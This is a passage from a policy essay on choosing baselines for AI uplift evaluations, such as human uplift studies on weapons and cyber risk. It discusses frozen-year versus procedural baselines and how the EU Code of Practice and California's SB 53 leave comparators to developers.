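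A baseline frozen at one year also becomes less informative as models improve. Eventually almost every new model, including small and cheap ones, may give large uplift over the tools of 2021. That would be a correct warning about the total danger, but it wouldn't help a developer decide which of two new models needs more protection. To decide that, the developer would need a second, higher threshold against the same baseline, or a comparison with current tools.

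Developers might find it easier to agree on a procedure than on a year. They could specify a search engine with AI answers switched off, a list of databases, a number of hours and a rule about asking other people for help. The web would still change and include more AI-written pages over time, but any developer could run the procedure. They could agree on it without accepting the same level of risk. If one developer required strong safeguards at a gain of 5 points and another at 10, outsiders could then see that the first was stricter.

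### What the rules require

Governments could require a common baseline, but existing rules leave most of the choice to developers. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its description of weapons risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, and it lists human uplift studies as a possible evaluation method. It doesn't specify which tools or which year developers should use as the baseline when judging whether the barriers are lower.

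Under the Code, a developer can avoid some requirements, including outside evaluation, if it shows, partly through benchmark scores, that its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". But developers choose their own reference models, so this doesn't make one company's results comparable with another's.

California's SB 53 comes closer to specifying a comparator. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website as the existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. This resembles a baseline without AI, although the law doesn't set a date for it. The exclusion also covers only information, so it's less clear how to treat a model that helps someone work out why their experiment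 failed. Each large developer sets its own thresholds.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. If each developer could choose its own baseline, their figures would be no easier to compare than today's. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by also requiring developers to report the success rate in each group, a dated list of the control group's tools, and results for one reference model.
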